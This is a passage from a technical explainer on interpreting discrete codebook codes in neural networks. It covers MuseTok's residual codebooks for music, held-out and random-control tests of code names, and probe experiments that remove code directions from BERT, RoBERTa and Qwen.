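V3's musical codes each covered one note, with twelve pitches as the labels. A whole bar has no such list, because it combines pitches, rhythm, harmony and texture. Huang, Novack and colleagues (2025), in *MuseTok*, represent each bar of written music, mostly for piano, by a series of codes. The first codebook supplies the code nearest to the bar's vector, the second supplies the code nearest to whatever the first left over, and so on. The version they analysed has eight codebooks of 1,024 codes, and the decoder receives the sum

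r = e⁽¹⁾ + e⁽²⁾ + … + e⁽⁸⁾

A code from a later codebook is a correction to the codes before it, so its musical effect may depend on them. A dictionary with one entry per code could therefore fail even if the full series of codes described the bar perfectly.

The researchers looked for concepts in whole codebooks rather than naming single codes:

- **Texture.** Single melodies, chorales and denser piano pieces had largely different sets of frequent codes in every codebook.
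- **Time signature.** The first codebook used much the same frequent codes for all six time signatures tested, and later ones increasingly used different codes.
- **Rhythm.** When the researchers moved a piece up or down by as much as six semitones, which changes every pitch but not the rhythm, the first codebook's vectors kept a similarity of over 70%. Vectors from later codebooks changed more.

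Huang and colleagues infer that the early codebooks mainly process rhythm and the outline of the melody, and that later ones process absolute pitch. They concede that the attributes are "not fully disentangled". Texture, for example, affects all eight codebooks. Their test also can't separate rhythm from the outline of the melody, because shifting the pitch of every note by the same amount preserves both.

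They also found that codes changed least when a piece moved by four semitones, followed by five and three, and most when it moved by six. They suggest that the codes capture musical intervals and how common each one is. Shared notes might explain the same pattern more simply. A C major chord (C, E, G) shares one note name with the original when it moves up by three, four or five semitones, but none when it moves up by one, two or six. Comparing shifts that preserve the same number of notes would help to decide between these explanations.

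### When does a plausible name count as a match?

A code is easy to name when the reader sees only some of its inputs. Suppose a code covers 200 words in a set of new stories, and 120 of them are names of baseball players. Those names could easily dominate the word cloud, so "baseball players" would seem a good name for the code, but it would be wrong for the other 80 words. If the stories mention players 600 times, the code would also miss 480 of those mentions.

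Held-out examples reveal both errors. One person writes the name and its boundaries using half of the data. Other people then read words from the other half, each in its sentence, and decide which fit the name without seeing the codes. The test should include near misses, such as baseball teams and football players. A name with written boundaries can be scored like any other label, and in this example its purity is 60% and its inverse purity is 20%.

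Researchers could test how easily readers find meaning where there is none by mixing the real codes with random groups of words that have the same sizes and word frequencies. Neither of the two language-model studies did this with its judges. Without such a comparison, an average rating of 1.89 out of 3 is hard to interpret, because random groups of words from film reviews might also seem to support a prediction.

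Garg and colleagues did use random controls when they intervened on their codes. They trained a probe to predict the label from a vector for the whole sentence, then removed from that vector the direction of the code assigned to the sentence's most important word. For comparison, they removed a random direction or the direction of another code in use. The table gives the probe's accuracy in four of the settings.

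| Model and collection | Nothing removed | Random direction | Another code | Assigned code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 87.8% | 81.9% | 62.0% | 5.9% |
| RoBERTa, news | 72.8% | 68.8% | 28.6% | 9.9% |
| BERT, film reviews | 82.5% | 82.4% | 77.6% | 53.1% |
| Qwen, news | 88.8% | 88.8% | 71.4% | 75.4% |

The assigned code mattered more than another code in eight of the nine settings, all except Qwen on news. This is good evidence that the codes capture directions that matter for the label. The second control is much more demanding than the first. On news, removing the wrong code lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa's probe by 44 percentage points, probably because the code vectors all point in similar directions. Their average cosine similarity is 0.91, where 1 means the same direction.

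RoBERTa's accuracy of 5.9% shows that information about the sentiment remained after the intervention. With two labels, a probe with no such information would be right about half the time, as BERT's was, but RoBERTa's probe gave the opposite answer for almost every review. The intervention moved the sentences to the wrong side of the probe's boundary without erasing the concept. The experiment also measured the effect on a separate probe, whereas Yu and colleagues measured it on the model's own output.

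Removing a code can show that it matters, but not that its name is right. Testing the name requires changing the code and checking for a specific effect that the name predicts. Wu and colleagues did this by changing the code and keeping the ink the same to see which digit appeared. Similarly, replacing the baseball code with the football code should change the sport and leave the rest of the story alone. For "entertainment", replacing code 137 with code 73 should turn a complaint into praise whether code 73 represents positive sentiment or successful entertainment. Replacing the code for "simply" with code 73 would help distinguish these readings, because a sentiment code should have the same effect there, while a code for successful entertainment should make little sense. The test would need the version of the network whose decoder receives only the codes, because otherwise the decoder could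 recover the original word from the unquantised vectors.
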